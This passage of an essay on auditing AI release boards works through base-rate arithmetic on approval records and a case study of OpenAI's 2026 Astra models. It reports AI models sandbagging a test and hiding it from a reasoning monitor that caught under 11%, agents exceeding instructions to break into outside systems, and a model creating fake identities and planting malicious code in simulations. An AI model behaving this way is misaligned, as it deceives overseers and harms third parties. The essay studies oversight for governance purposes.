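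Sometimes the developer makes the changes after submission but before the vote. Suppose the security expert asks on Tuesday whether the monitor can catch an attack split over several conversations. It can't, so the engineers fix it by the following Monday, and the board approves the release five to nothing. The board has prevented a bad release, but its voting record shows an ordinary approval.

The remaining explanation is deference. Members may trust the chief executive too much, lack the time to read the file, or keep quiet for fear of losing their seats.

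| Explanation | What an auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Good proposals | Few changes during review, and outside testers who also find little wrong |
| Anticipated refusals | Safeguards that staff added before submission because they expected the board to demand them |
| Changes before the vote | Differences between the model the board received and the model it approved |
| Deference | Few changes and few questions, even when the file has obvious gaps |

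Several of these can be true of the same board. If management has been anticipating refusals, there should also be evidence of how it learned what the board would refuse. It might have learned from hard questions, strict conditions or an early refusal, or from what members have written in public. If the members have never done any of these things, it is hard to see what management could have been anticipating.

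### What twenty approvals can show

A board that would refuse one release in ten has a 12% chance of approving twenty in a row (0.9²⁰). A board that never refuses is certain to approve all twenty, so it is about eight times as likely to produce that record.

The auditor's conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand, so this doesn't mean that the board is eight times as likely to be useless. An auditor who thought there was a 50% chance that the board never refuses should now put that chance at 89%. One who thought the chance was 10% should now put it at about 48%.

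The calculation also depends on how often a working board would refuse.

| Share of submissions a working board would refuse | Chance that it approves twenty in a row | How strongly twenty approvals favour "never refuses" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 36% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10% | 12% | 8 to 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 87 to 1 |

Twenty approvals without a refusal are strong evidence that a board isn't doing its job if it should refuse one release in five, but weak evidence if release boards disagree with management as rarely as the Israeli directors did.

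When management anticipates a board's objections, the board refuses fewer releases and belongs in a higher row of the table. Suppose the board would refuse one in ten of the releases the chief executive wants to propose, but the chief executive fixes nine in ten of those before submitting them. The board then refuses about 1% of what it receives. A run of twenty approvals is now only 1.2 times as likely from a board that never refuses as from this one, although this board's influence on releases is unchanged. The refusal rate is therefore least informative about boards that management takes seriously.

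The calculation treats the twenty decisions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten of the releases were small variations on one model, they give an auditor much less evidence than ten different models would. A single refusal rules out the hypothesis that the board never refuses, but it doesn't prove that the board would refuse an important release. Management could also arrange a refusal of something it didn't much want to launch.

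### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI held back work on a model, released a model and cancelled a model within two months in 2026. The company has made little public about who decided what, so it is hard to tell what part its safety bodies played.

| Date | Decision | Who made it, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Pause Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Not public |
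| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra | "OpenAI leadership", after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| September 28 (announced) | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public |

OpenAI announced the August pause the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The pause covered internal activities that did not yet meet stricter rules on matters such as network access and protection of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government doesn't seem to have ordered the pause.

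OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for a different reason. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept some larger runs on hold for longer and restarted a large one on August 28. These decisions concerned training and internal use, where the safety committee's power to intervene is less clear than it is for releases.

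The September release is the best documented of the three. According to OpenAI's system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches the 2025 procedure. The same wording appears later that month for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That wording does not show whether the directors' Safety and Security Committee reviewed any of these launches, asked for changes or only received a briefing.

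OpenAI made substantial changes before releasing Astra, besides opening the model's advanced cyber functions in stages. OpenAI's automated attackers found new ways to make Astra help write exploits, and engineers added protections against them. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, while OpenAI's comparison model, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. But engineers routinely improve safeguards, and nothing public shows whether a safety body demanded these changes, whether staff expected such a demand, or whether they would have made the changes anyway.

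The release also left serious questions open. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance if Astra attempted it. The UK government's AI Security Institute had limited time for its own tests and could not finish those measuring how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

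A careful board could have approved Astra despite this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding work. But it would be surprising if every member of a careful board had been satisfied. The advisory group's written reasoning may record objections, so an auditor should ask for it first.

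### The cancelled model

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions.

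*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult. Making that trade-off means judging how much risk to accept for a more useful product, which is the kind of question a release board exists to answer. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it.

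Suppose the researchers persuaded the chief executive to withdraw the model before any committee saw it. The committee's record would still show no refusals, although the company had stopped a model. Perhaps the chief executive expected the committee to refuse, in which case its power mattered, or perhaps he or she would have cancelled the release even without a committee. Outsiders can't tell which, or rule out that the committee halted the release itself.

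Reports also differ on whether to call this a cancellation. Beaumont describes a delay, while Jackson writes that OpenAI scrapped a release planned for October but will use the same base model for later versions. Anyone counting refusals needs a rule for such cases. A sensible one is to record a refusal when a company withdraws a specific version for safety reasons, even if it later releases an improved version.

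Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's committee has ever refused a release. When O'Brien asked in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to answer, saying its proceedings were confidential. His silence is hardly evidence either way, because he might have wanted to avoid an embarrassing headline if the committee had never refused a release, or to protect details of a dangerous model if it had.

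### Whether the process worked

There is a fairly strong case that OpenAI's process worked for GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff found a problem and reported it, and the company gave up a planned release on the eve of its annual developer conference. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for this and notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that cared only about sales would probably have launched the model with a few warnings.

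But the decision came when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Beaumont reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Its president was due at a White House event on AI the next day. In those circumstances, even a company with a weak safety process might have held back a model that scored badly on tests of deception. The process would face a harder test if a similar model were ready for release when scrutiny was low and a rival was about to launch.

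Jackson mainly argues that no private company should make this decision, however well it decides. Companies gain from having the best model on the market, and OpenAI's restraint doesn't stop a competitor from releasing something worse. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI deserves this much trust, since it has repeatedly failed to secure its models and took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants regulation that would let governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

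Someone can think OpenAI made a good decision and still think a public authority should have made it. A release board can't answer the objection about competitors, because it governs only one company. It can partly answer the objection about self-interest if its members have no stake in the launch and can't lose their seats for refusing. But a government regulator would find it just as hard to prove its worth. If it approved twenty models in a row, the public would need to know whether it was careful, feared or captured, and the measures below would apply to it too.

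The release of GPT-6 Astra is a reason not to judge the process by one good decision. OpenAI had a test in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. According to Jackson, the UK AI Security Institute reported less than four weeks after the launch that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In those simulations, Astra created fake identities and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation.

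The results come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. They show how an accurate file could reassure a board too much, but they don't prove that the release was a mistake. An auditor could ask whether the institute's results would have changed any member's vote, and whether the company has since added a similar test to its files.

### Five things an auditor could measure

An auditor with access to a board's papers can learn much more than the refusal rate shows. The most direct measure is what changed between submission and release, which the auditor can find by comparing the model, safeguards and customer list in the first complete file with what the company launched. If Heron's monitor judged each conversation separately at submission but could follow an attacker across several accounts at release, somebody improved it during the review. The list of members' questions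 should show whether the board was responsible.

The auditor should check whether the company met the board's conditions rather than only count them. A board that imposes two conditions and delays the launch until both are in place may have more effect than one that imposes ten and checks none. If the board approved Heron on condition that new customers prove their identity before they get an account, for example, the auditor can try to open one under a false name.

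Delays show whether the board can make management give up something it values. The useful figure is the time between the launch date management wanted and the actual launch, excluding days lost to ordinary engineering problems. A slow or disorganised board also causes delays, so a long delay isn't a sign of quality. But if the board's review has never delayed a launch, either the files were excellent or the launch date took priority over the review.

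Dissents can provide much more evidence than final decisions, because each review produces five judgements instead of one. On the example board, each member wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, so about eight of twenty safe releases should draw at least one objection in the sealed first vote. If members judge independently, the chance of no objections to any of the twenty is about one in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). With the shared errors described earlier, it is about one in 1,300. A board with no first-vote objections in twenty releases is almost certainly not working as the example assumes.

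The strongest test is to give the board a file with a planted fault. Airports use a similar method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. The auditor could reuse the incomplete file suggested for testing candidates, with a new name for the model. The board should ask for the missing results or refuse to approve the release without them.

A few such files can provide more evidence about a board than years of real decisions. Suppose two files contain serious faults that are as hard to spot as the problems in a typical unsafe model. The honest board in the example, which stops 91% of unsafe models, would approve both files less than 1% of the time. A captured board, where three of the five members approve everything, stops only 36% of unsafe models and would approve both files 41% of the time. Missing both faults is therefore about 54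 times as likely for the captured board as for the honest one, compared with 8 times for twenty approvals in the earlier calculation.

Planted files also take up members' time. If each takes a member four days, two a year would take eight days, in a job that already takes about 44. The auditor can reduce the time needed by planting faults in short extracts, such as the report on a minor update. The secretary must know which files are false, so that nobody mistakes a decision on one for permission to launch a real model. Members should know in advance that the board uses such tests, but not when. Some might then take real files less seriously because they suspect a test, though it seems at least as likely that they would read every file more carefully.

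### How people could game the measures

Each measure becomes less reliable once somebody's reputation or bonus depends on it.

| Measure | How somebody could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between submission and release | Management submits a weaker version than it means to launch, then appears to give way | Comparing the file with the launch plan from a month earlier |
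| Conditions imposed and met | The board "imposes" work that engineers have already finished, or words a condition so vaguely that anything meets it | Checking the engineers' task list, and having outside testers try each safeguard |
| Delays | Management puts a later launch date in the file than the one it has given to sales staff | Using the earliest date in any internal plan, with the reason for each delay recorded at the time |
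| Recorded dissents | A friendly member objects now and then for show, or members agree on their first votes in private | Checking whether each objection cites a fact, and whether the member pursued it |
| Planted faults | Somebody warns the members, or the auditor chooses faults that nobody could miss | Telling only the secretary, and copying faults from real failures at other companies |

The board might also refuse a safe release just to look independent. A company should therefore never set a target number of refusals, conditions or dissents. A target of one refusal a year would give management a reason to submit one model that it wouldn't mind the board refusing.

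Using several measures together helps because it is harder to fake all of them consistently. In a hypothetical example, two boards have each approved twenty releases and refused none.

| Over twenty approvals | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases changed after members' questions | 9 | 1 |
| Conditions that management had not already planned | 6 | 0 |
| Launches delayed by at least a week | 5 | 0 |
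| Releases with at least one first-vote objection | 8 | 0 |
| Planted faults noticed | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Board A has clearly affected the company's releases, even though it has never refused one. Board B's members missed every planted fault, which its chief executive couldn't explain by arguing that the proposals were too good to need changing.

A third board might have changed as little as Board B but noticed all four faults. Its members can evidently find faults in a file, so the likely explanations are that the proposals were good or that staff had already changed what they thought the board would refuse. The auditor could ask the people who prepared the launches what they changed because they expected the board to object. Staff might answer in a way that flatters the board, so the auditor should look for emails and earlier drafts that support what they say. If a draft from March offers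 Heron to everybody and a note from April reads "the board won't accept this without identity checks", the board influenced that release before receiving the file.

The board's members and management shouldn't choose the auditor alone, and the auditor should report to the same outside authority that receives notice of changes to the board's powers. Most of the details would have to stay confidential, since they describe weaknesses in models that people are using. But a company could publish yearly totals of submissions, changes, conditions, delays, dissents and refusals without naming a model. If there were so few releases that readers could guess which one the board had refused, the company could delay the figures by a year.
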